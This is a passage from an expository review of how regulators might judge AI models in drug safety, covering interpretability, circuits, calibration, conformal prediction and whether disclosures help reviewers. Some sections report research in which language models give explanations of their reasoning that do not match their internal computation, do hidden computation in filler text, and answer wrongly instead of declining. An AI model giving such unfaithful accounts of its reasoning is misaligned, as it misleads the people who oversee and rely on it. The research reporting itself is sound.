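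Deleting steps one at a time gives a similar result. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues with three commercial models, in which only about 10 per cent of the steps individually affected the answer. Removing a step improved the answer about as often as it worsened it. But this method can't distinguish a useless step from one that repeats something elsewhere in the text, so the true share of useful steps may be higher.

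Even a careful reader can't reliably tell which steps in a model's written reasoning matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the text gave reasonable clues to the important steps when the answer was wrong, but hardly any when it was right. Some of the computation also never appears in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with meaningless filler text in place of reasoning. On one set of arithmetic problems, the filler raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 3 points on the same problems and slightly lowered its score on multiplication. Where filler helps, the model must be doing useful computation that a reader can't find in the text.

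Many researchers still treat a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used the technique, and found that 217 relied on it to show how a model worked or that it was safe. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. Barez and colleagues want anyone who offers a chain of thought as an explanation to provide separate evidence that it is faithful. They still see reason to read these texts, which can help people communicate with a model and monitor it.

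### Circuits, and whether two analysts would find the same one

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its answer against its internal computation. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features inside the network estimated the size of the answer, much as a lookup table would, while others did more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

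A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that supposedly produces one of a model's behaviours. Circuits are the closest thing researchers now have to a full mechanistic explanation. A standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, software runs the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version, perhaps with different names. It then estimates how much each connection contributes to the right answer and keeps the most important ones. To test the circuit, it disables the other connections and checks whether the model still gets the answer right.

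Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who did this would tell a regulator the same thing. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic, and a circuit could be part of that description. Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make and took every option from published software:

| Choice | Options |
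|---|---|
| How to score the connections | 7 |
| How to disable a connection | 7 |
| How to corrupt the sentence | 4 |
| How to measure whether the circuit works | 4 |
| Where to set the cut-off for including connections | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 |

Some options can't be combined, which left 18,480 possible analyses. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and success criteria before the main run, and wrote two abstracts in advance so that neither result could be presented as a surprise. A fixed program, with no language model involved, turned each circuit into a statement for the regulator about which part of the network was mainly responsible (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

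One of the scoring methods failed to run, and many other analyses found no circuit that met the cut-off, so 7,561 analyses produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random would differ 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections.

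Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a regulator should accept such a statement. The company lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all and reports the share that supports the most common statement. With a tolerance of α, the statement is acceptable if

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent require shares of 95, 90 and 80 per cent, so a share of 41.1 per cent falls far short of all three. The choice of how to measure whether the circuit works had the most influence, but requiring everyone to use the same measure reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. When Mahale dropped circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible.

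The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. It is also more lenient than it looks. If 80 of 100 analyses produced one statement and 20 produced another, the first would pass at the loosest tolerance, yet two analyses picked at random would have different results about 32 per cent of the time. Even if every analysis produced the same statement, it could be false, because they could all share the same flaw. And a company that reports only one analysis may have chosen the one it prefers.

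Mahale studied one small, old model and one task, and discarded more than half of the analyses that ran. The circuits were more consistent than random sets of connections of the same size, so they contain some information. Nobody knows whether circuits in a liver model would be more stable. Neither the FDA nor the EMA asks for circuits, and anyone who wants them to start should first ask how many other circuits would have worked equally well.

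### The 53-point gap and acting on an explanation

Even a correct finding about a model's internals may not help anyone fix its errors. Konrad and colleagues cite the clearest test of this, a clinical experiment reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general model, detected 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 per cent.

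The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal signals as input, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Its AUC was 98.2 per cent, and the 53-point gap is the difference between that figure and 45.1.

That figure exaggerates the problem because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUC. An AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, while 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards detected at one cut-off. A fair comparison would use the probe's detection rate when it raises as many false alarms as the model. The researchers also used keywords to decide whether an answer recognised the hazard, and these missed many answers that did. Better keywords raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9 per cent, which cuts the gap by more than half. Because a probe learns from labelled cases, its success shows that the information is present in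 the network, but not that the network uses it to write answers.

The more important result came when Basu and colleagues used their findings to try to make the models recognise the hazards they had missed. They tested four methods of changing internal signals, one on Steerling-8B, a model designed around labelled medical concepts, and the other three on Qwen. For the last two methods, the table gives the strongest version tested.

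| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Twenty internal features associated with hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Signals in layer 22, moved towards those for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Signals in layer 23, moved in the same way but further | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

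Changing the labelled concepts worked about as well as changing random ones, although the labelled concepts had seemed the most promising because people could read them. The last method did best but still left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Even this result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers worked out which way to move the signals from the same cases they then tried to correct.

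These were two small models on one task. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer cases and found that in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, the reasoning included the right next step but the decision did not follow it. This failure was much rarer than the gap in the small models, but the two aren't comparable because the study compared the decision with the model's text, not with its internal signals.

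For compound X, a sponsor might show that the liver network contains a clear signal for reactive rings. The prediction still might not depend on that signal, and strengthening it might change nothing or make correct predictions wrong. Deleting the asthma term from the interpretable pneumonia model, by contrast, had a predictable effect because the term was part of the calculation.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe more modestly, as an independent alarm that flags doubtful cases for a person to review. A regulator could judge the alarm by how many errors it catches and how often it goes off needlessly. The probe would then count as credibility evidence, and nobody would need to settle whether it explains the model.

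### When several mechanisms fit the same observations

Another difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, which philosophers call underdetermination. More accurate models and better-written explanations would not remove it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, illustrates it with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round, yellow peas with wrinkled, green ones. All the offspring were round and yellow, but when he crossed these with each other, wrinkled and green peas reappeared in fixed proportions.

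In Mendel's account, each plant carries two hereditary factors for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each at random. McCormick compares this with a deliberately silly alternative in which two weighted coin tosses make each pea round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents were. Both accounts predict the same proportions, so a million more peas from the same cross would not help choose between them.

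A different cross would. If a grower crosses the round, yellow hybrids with wrinkled, green plants, Mendel's account predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coins give the same proportions as before. With 1,600 peas, the expected numbers are:

| Type of pea | Original cross, either account | New cross, Mendel's factors | New cross, coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, yellow | 900 | 400 | 900 |
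| Round, green | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Wrinkled, yellow | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Wrinkled, green | 100 | 400 | 100 |

McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on simulated data from the original cross and used them to predict the results of the new one. Networks that had predicted the original cross about equally well made different predictions for the new cross. When the training data also included the new cross, labelled as such, disagreement among the best networks' predictions fell by about two-thirds.

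Accuracy therefore can't establish a mechanism if a rival mechanism would have been just as accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives a medical example. A count of reported cases depends both on how many people are infected and on how many infections doctors detect. A thousand reported cases could mean 10,000 infections with 10 per cent detected, or 2,000 with half detected. Testing a random sample of the population would distinguish between these possibilities, but counting reported cases for another year would not.

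A coherent story can't establish a mechanism either. In the nineteenth century, many people blamed epidemics on bad air. The theory seemed to work because foul places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health. Other kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between water sources in cholera outbreaks, later showed that the cause was something else. McCormick worries that language models make this mistake easier by turning a set of possible explanations into one fluent account.

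The liver model could have the same problem, because it may be unclear what its network responds to. If most of the harmless compounds with compound X's ring came from one laboratory, the network could have learned to recognise either the ring or some other feature common to that laboratory's compounds. The sponsor could test which by running the model on other laboratories' compounds that contain the ring.

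Second, it may be unclear how the harmful compounds of this type injure the liver. Suppose they all form a reactive product and also block the flow of bile. Either could be the cause, and a model could predict the injuries perfectly without showing which one is. A laboratory could test this by exposing liver cells to such a compound while blocking the enzyme that makes the reactive product. If the cells survive, the product probably caused the injuries, but if they die as before, the bile explanation becomes more likely.

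McCormick wants anyone who presents a mechanism to say which alternatives remain and name at least one test that could prove the mechanism wrong. The chemistry paragraph on compound X would be far more useful to a reviewer if it did this. But the reviewer may not need to know which mechanism is right. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under every explanation that still fits the evidence. The sponsor can leave the mechanism open if lighter monitoring would catch either kind of injury in time. If lighter monitoring would miss a slow blockage of bile, the sponsor should run the enzyme experiment first or keep the full monitoring.

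## Whether stated uncertainty can be relied on

On the evidence view, a sponsor can leave its model unexplained if it states honestly how uncertain the output is, but that statement can itself be wrong. A model might estimate compound X's risk of liver injury at 5 per cent when 12 per cent of such compounds cause it, and a reviewer could not detect the error from the number alone. Researchers who have checked many such statements against real results have found that they tend to be accurate for molecules like those the developers already had, but are often wrong for new kinds.

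### Three reasons a prediction may be wrong

The first reason is noise in the data. Laboratories sometimes get different results for the same chemical, as with the Ames test, and records of liver injury are probably at least as noisy. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, and training a model on more results of the same quality would not remove it.

The second is limited knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. If the developers had data on only a few compounds with X's central ring, several models could fit those data equally well but give different predictions for X. Data on more compounds with that ring would reduce this uncertainty. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) uses this common division into two kinds and treats uncertainty about the choice of model as epistemic.

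Reviewers benefit from separating out a third kind of uncertainty, which is that the model or the question may be wrong. For example, the sponsor's database might record only liver failure while the trial doctors also worry about milder injury, or the model might ignore the dose. More data of the same kind would then make the sponsor more confident in a wrong answer, as it would have with the asthma patients in the pneumonia records.

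A confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The interval for the liver model's sensitivity, about 68 to 99 per cent, reflects the small number of compounds tested and the random noise in their results. It shows how much the estimate might change if the developers tested a different 20 harmful compounds from the same source. It does not widen to account for differences between that source and compound X, consistent errors in the records, or a mismatch between the database's definition of injury and the reviewer's.

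### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. To check this, a reviewer groups compounds by the risk the model gave them and counts how many turned out to be harmful. These figures are invented:

| Stated risk | Compounds | Harmful, if the model is calibrated | Harmful in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 48 |
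| 20% | 200 | 40 | 44 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 57 |

The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. But in the first row, 12 per cent of the compounds were harmful against a stated risk of 5 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Compound X is in that group, so the model is least reliable where the sponsor wants to use it.

The check needs many compounds. With only 20 in the first row, a reviewer would expect one to be harmful if the model were calibrated, and up to three would not be surprising. But if the true rate were 12 per cent, three or fewer would still be harmful about 79 per cent of the time, so the reviewer would probably miss the fault.

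A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10 per cent of all compounds are harmful, a program that gives every compound a 10 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the harmful compounds from the rest. A reviewer therefore needs measures such as sensitivity as well as the calibration table.

Calibration can also get worse over time. Friesacher and colleagues trained models on older results from 15 of AstraZeneca's internal laboratory tests, each with between about 5,000 and 92,000 measured compounds, and evaluated them on newer results. The compounds changed most in tests that belonged to a single drug project, because chemists moved from one family of molecules to another. On those tests, averaging 25 neural networks, a popular way to get better probabilities, rarely beat a single network. Adjusting the probabilities after training, using a separate set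 of compounds, improved them in only 8 of the 15 tests, and it helped less the more the compounds had changed. The best method in one period was often not the best in the next, so Friesacher and colleagues want companies to re-evaluate their models whenever newer data arrive.

### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, called the coverage. The method has a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to use an opaque model. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

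Suppose another of the sponsor's models predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how toxic a compound is to liver cells in a dish. The sponsor accepts a 10 per cent chance that the range will miss the true value. It then follows the recipe that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

1. Set aside 99 compounds with known results that played no part in training. These are the calibration compounds.
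2. Run the model on each and record the error, meaning the distance between prediction and result.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 1.2 points.
4. For a new compound, report the prediction plus or minus 1.2. If the model predicts 3.0, the range is 1.8 to 4.2.

With *n* calibration compounds and an error target of α, the sponsor takes error number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

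which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method works because, if the new compound comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are sorted. In 90 of the 100 places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors, so the range contains the true value. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so a bad model's ranges contain the true value as often as a good model's, but they are too wide to be useful.

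For a yes-or-no question, the method returns a set of answers instead of a range. The set may contain "harmful", "harmless", both or occasionally neither. A set with both answers always counts as correct, though it amounts to "don't know". A sponsor could reach any coverage target by returning both answers for every compound, so a reviewer should also check how often the model gives a definite answer.

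The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration compounds. With any one set of 99, the true coverage will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. That range is tolerable, and a larger set narrows it. The more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the new compound and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same source. This may not be true of a new drug, which a company often develops because it differs from the old ones.

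### What an average of 90 per cent can hide

Even when the condition holds, coverage can differ between types of compound. Suppose that, of 1,000 future compounds, 800 are of familiar types and 200 are novel, and that the ranges cover 95 per cent of the familiar ones and 70 per cent of the novel ones. The ranges then miss 40 familiar compounds and 60 novel ones, so overall coverage is 90 per cent, as promised. But if compound X is novel, its chance of a miss is 30 per cent, not 10. *SpeedCP* (2025) reports this pattern in a collection of small molecules, where the standard method fell below its target coverage in some regions because it applies one cut-off everywhere.

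The same can happen between harmful and harmless compounds. If 10 per cent of compounds are harmful, a method could cover 95 per cent of the harmless ones and only 45 per cent of the harmful ones and still cover 90 per cent overall. Something similar happens in predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Most molecules in the standard dataset can. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found that coverage of the minority that cannot was 64.8 per cent on randomly chosen test molecules and 61.3 per cent on new types. Calibrating each group separately raised the 61.3 per cent to 94.1 per cent. This takes little extra work, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for it whenever one kind of error matters more than the other.

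### How coverage holds up on new molecules and patients

Chemists often classify molecules by scaffold, the framework of rings and links left after removing the side groups. Researchers imitate the arrival of a new drug family by keeping some scaffolds out of training and testing the model on those. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (Srivastava and Kassetty, 2026) uses this test for lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

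In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022) instead tested models for 12 toxicity-related targets on compounds published years after the training data. They also applied models trained on public data to compounds that the chemical company BASF had tested itself. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly took five models of kidney-disease risk trained on one group of people and tested them on another.

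| Study and prediction | Promised coverage | On data like the calibration data | On new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Kassetty, lipophilicity | 90% | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| Morger and colleagues, 12 toxicity-related targets | 80% | 81% | 56% |
| Morger and colleagues, liver toxicity | 80% | 81% | 47% |
| *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness*, kidney disease | 90% | 80 to 98% | 21 to 25% |

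The size of the drop depends on the property as well as on how new the molecules are. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested models on the 15 per cent of molecules that were structurally furthest from the rest. For entry into the brain, the average gap between target and actual coverage grew from about 3 percentage points to more than 40. For blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells whose disruption can cause dangerous rhythms, the gap stayed below 4 points. Srivastava and Kassetty, however, found that coverage for entry into the brain never fell below the target, the only property for which they found this. So a reviewer can't tell whether a guarantee still holds just from knowing that a molecule is new.

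The liver result is closest to compound X. Only 15 of the newest BASF compounds were toxic to the liver, and the model's answer sets included the right answer for just 20 per cent of them. Morger and colleagues suspect that the public and BASF data recorded different things, because the results came from different tests and species, with BASF measuring liver toxicity in rats. Unfamiliar chemistry was probably not the main cause, because the public and BASF molecules looked broadly alike. A mismatch in what was measured is uncertainty of the third kind, a wrong question, and the model's stated coverage did not reflect it.

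Recalibrating with data closer to the new compounds often restores coverage. When Morger and colleagues replaced the calibration compounds with 90 that BASF had tested earlier, coverage for liver toxicity rose to 82 per cent (80 per cent for the toxic compounds). But the share of definite answers fell from 89 to 38 per cent, and those answers were right only about half the time. The stated uncertainty was now accurate, and it showed that the model was of little use for these compounds. This is a good outcome for a reviewer, because the model had looked far more decisive before recalibration.

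Srivastava and Kassetty likewise restored coverage to 90.4 per cent by calibrating on 428 molecules with new scaffolds. The model and test molecules were unchanged. The sponsor of an unusual molecule may have no such set to calibrate on. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tried to work without one by giving more weight to old compounds that resemble the new ones and making no predictions for the half of the new compounds with the least support. This cut the gap from 41 points to less than 2 on Tox21, a public set of toxicity tests, but left a gap of 21 points when predicting whether compounds enter the brain.

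A sponsor might instead offer to discard the model's least certain predictions and rely on the rest. Srivastava and Kassetty found that this mostly removed familiar molecules rather than unfamiliar ones. Their model's uncertainty was highest for molecules whose closest known relatives had widely differing values, and it had little to do with novelty. An unfamiliar molecule could therefore be given low uncertainty if its nearest relatives had similar values. The study tested only one type of model, and another type's uncertainty might depend more on novelty.

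### Drawing the boundary of what a model covers

The OECD principles require a defined applicability domain, which should warn a reviewer when a molecule is too unlike the training data. Developers usually draw the boundary by distance, by density or by both. For distance, they describe each molecule as a list of chemical fragments and measure the overlap with the most similar training compound:

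similarity = shared fragments ÷ all fragments found in either molecule

If compound X has 40 fragments, its nearest relative has 50, and they share 30, then they have 60 distinct fragments between them and their similarity is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The developer picks a cut-off, perhaps 0.4, and treats anything below it as outside the domain. To assess density, the developer counts the nearby training compounds, since one close relative is weaker support than twenty.

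Both methods depend on how the developer describes a molecule, which could be by its fragments or by properties such as weight, charge and solubility. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, compared several measures of novelty and found that they often disagreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.32. Measures based on fragments and on physical properties agreed even less, at about 0.2. Compound X could therefore be inside the domain on one definition and outside it on another, so a reviewer who is told that it is inside also needs to know which definition the sponsor used.

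Zheng and colleagues also tested models on the molecules that were most remote in their properties and had the fewest neighbours. Across six tasks, the median increase in error was 87 per cent compared with an ordinary test on new scaffolds. For liver injury, the AUC of a simple neural network fell from 0.81 to 0.58, not far above guessing. The AUC of a more advanced network fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.73, in the single run they completed.

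The simple network's results for entry into the brain were worse than guessing, and it grew more confident as its predictions became less accurate. From the least to the most remote fifth of the test molecules, the average probability it gave for entering the brain rose from 71 to 91 per cent, while the share that actually entered it fell from 65 to 14 per cent. The advanced network did not rank the molecules backwards, but it also did worse on remote molecules than on the ordinary test. A sponsor can look for the same fault by plotting its model's errors against distance from the training data, which would be more informative than a boundary line.

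### Language models that answer when they should not

A study summary drafted by a language model usually gives no probabilities for its claims. Readers have to judge their reliability from the wording, which can be just as fluent when the content is false. One way to measure this problem is to ask a model many hard factual questions, allow it to decline, and count how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

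Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* does this with questions on health, science, law, business and other fields. The firm, which tests AI models independently, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to get right. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

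The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly, not the share of all its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79 per cent of the questions right and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it does not get right, so its hallucination rate is high despite its accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, but a model can get a low rate by declining most questions. Net scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0, and the current version is harder.

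Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent and a few hours later gave 2 per cent. OpenAI said the changes to the page were fixes that made the numbers its best estimate. The 2 per cent and 59 per cent figures come from different tests and different versions of the model, so they don't contradict each other. But a sponsor could truthfully report either in an application as "the hallucination rate", and a reviewer would need to know the questions and the denominator to interpret it. Neither figure is much evidence of how a model performs when it summarises a study it has been given, which is a different task from recalling facts.

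A sponsor could also ask the model how sure it is, but older work gives reasons for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after its initial training, but less so after the further training that made it a usable assistant. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models to state their confidence in words or percentages and found that they usually overstated it, though more capable models did better. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so a sponsor would have to test the one it uses. It could have the model attach a percentage to every factual statement in its summaries, then check a random sample against the study files. If 30 out of 200 statements marked "95 per cent" are wrong, when about 10 should be, a reviewer knows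 how far to discount the unchecked ones.

### Errors where nobody knows the answer

That check works because the study file contains the right answers. Rathkopf argues that errors are hardest for people to detect at the frontier of knowledge. Anyone can see that a picture of a six-fingered hand is wrong, because everyone knows what hands look like. When a model describes a molecule that nobody has studied, readers have no such knowledge to check the description against, and its least supported claims may be the most convincing.

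Rathkopf does not conclude that science should avoid such models. He calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" only if it changes people's conclusions, was not introduced as a deliberate simplification, and cannot be anticipated. Scientists can manage a model's errors if they know where it tends to make them. AlphaFold 3 gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and low-scoring regions appear as loose strands, unlike the compact parts around them. High-scoring predictions have agreed well with later experiments. Scientists can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts without understanding the network, which is close to what the evidence view requires.

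The AlphaFold example depends on a large archive of structures that laboratories had already worked out. Developers trained the confidence score on that archive, and later experiments could show whether the score was accurate. Rathkopf discusses models of molecules and weather, and says explicitly that language models differ from them. The language model's claim that compound X will not harm the liver has no such archive behind it. Any confidence attached to that claim would rest on the model's record with other compounds, and the results from BASF and the kidney patients suggest that such a record may not carry over to new cases.

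### Which statements a reviewer can check

A reviewer can test most statements of uncertainty, provided that the sponsor hands over results for individual compounds and not just a summary figure.

| What the sponsor states | Data that would test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model catches 90% of harmful compounds, with an interval of 68 to 99% | The list of test compounds, their known outcomes and the model's verdicts | Whether X resembles those compounds |
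| X has a 5% risk | Outcomes for several hundred other compounds with a stated risk near 5%, including some close to X | The true risk of X, which no record of other compounds can settle |
| The ranges have 90% coverage | Results for compounds outside the calibration set, counted separately for novel and harmful ones, with the share of definite answers | Coverage for types of compound missing from the data |
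| X is inside the applicability domain | The training structures, the measure and cut-off, and the model's errors at different distances | Whether a different measure would put X outside |
| The language model's summary is 95% reliable | The study files and a random sample of statements | Important facts that the summary omits |
| The database measures the right kind of injury | How each source defined liver injury, in which species and at what dose | How far animal or older human results apply to X's patients |

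The last row depends more on a toxicologist's judgement than on statistics, and is probably where the BASF predictions went wrong. For the second and third rows, the usual obstacle is a shortage of relevant compounds. If the sponsor has results for only six compounds with X's central ring, it should report that number alongside the model's overall score. Even if the model was right about all six, its true error rate on such compounds could be as high as 39 per cent.

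## Whether disclosure helps reviewers catch errors

An accurate explanation or error rate achieves little if the recipient makes the same decision as before, or a worse one. For example, the break-even calculation favours interpretable models only if explanations help reviewers catch misses they would otherwise overlook. Researchers have tested whether disclosure helps by giving people AI advice, varying the information that accompanies it, and counting how often they follow the advice when it is wrong. Most participants have been members of the public or clinicians, not medicines reviewers.

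### Explanations added to a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of disclosure directly. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They received a suggested answer and a confidence score from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

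On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its score reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw the highlights reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its answer more often in both cases. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious.

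Reviewers' average accuracy can stay the same or even rise while they miss more of the errors that matter to a regulator. Suppose that, among 1,000 compounds, explanations lead reviewers to accept 20 more correct clearances and 10 more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by one percentage point, but they also clear 10 more toxic compounds.

Better explanations may not be the answer, because some of these were already good. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a published study guide, and participants still did no better than with the score alone. More people rated the AI's help as useful when it came with the best explanations than when it came with only a score (70 per cent against 57 per cent on the beer reviews), so reviewers' opinions of an explanation are weak evidence that it helps them.

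The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of those were among the 25 with the lowest confidence scores. Someone who carefully reread only those 25 could have corrected nearly all its errors. Yet in a sample of participants who described how they had used the AI, only 22 per cent mentioned the score. The experiment also can't show how much the score helped, because no group saw the AI's answer without it. And a score that works on beer reviews may fail on new molecules, as one did for predictions of whether molecules enter the brain.

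Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI had low confidence in it. Participants then followed these answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting an answer is not enough to find the right one. But a medicines reviewer who distrusts a prediction about an impurity can ask for an Ames test, so a disclosure would be useful even if it only raised doubts about the right compounds.

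### People who could see the whole formula

Rudin prefers models that people can follow directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such models in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

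People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model's predicted price was much too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

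Two of the later experiments suggest why. In one, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the other, a note telling some participants that the apartment was unusual essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The researchers think the details of the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

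These results weaken the argument for giving the trial doctor a list of points for Drug A. The doctor might spot an impossible blood value in the list, but might also focus on the points and miss it. The note about unusual apartments resembles a warning that a compound lies outside a model's applicability domain, so even a transparent model may need such a warning. However, the participants were laypeople earning a small flat fee, and the results may not apply to doctors, who know what a normal blood value looks like.

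### Clinicians and a biased model

Professional knowledge was not enough to protect clinicians from errors in an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 457 hospital clinicians read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not.

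A biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about 9 points with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than 4 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians did not recover from the decline even though the explanations clearly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

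The researchers who used heat maps to find shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks were looking for faults, had thousands of images and could test their suspicions. The clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time. A medicines reviewer with a working copy of the model and several months to examine it is closer to the researchers' position, so the clinical experiment may understate how much explanations could help in drug review. The experiment is a better guide to how a trial doctor would use them.

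Newer experiments use language models, and some are closer to drug safety review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), two pairs of trained reviewers searched clinical notes for skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. One pair worked without AI. The other received a language model's initial assessment with supporting evidence, which they could verify, change or accept. Because no one received the assessment without the evidence, the study can't show what the evidence adds. With only four reviewers, the effect of the AI is also hard to separate from differences between people.

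*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a larger kind of test, in which physicians interview simulated patients with or without live suggestions from an AI. The researchers expected the suggestions to make physicians more accurate overall but also more likely to submit the AI's wrong diagnoses, so they measured both. Any trial of AI assistance for reviewers should also measure both. However, this study did not compare different kinds of disclosure.

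### The missing comparison in drug review

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how many errors medicines reviewers catch when given an explanation, an uncertainty estimate or both. Both sides in the dispute over disclosure therefore rely on studies of other people doing other tasks.

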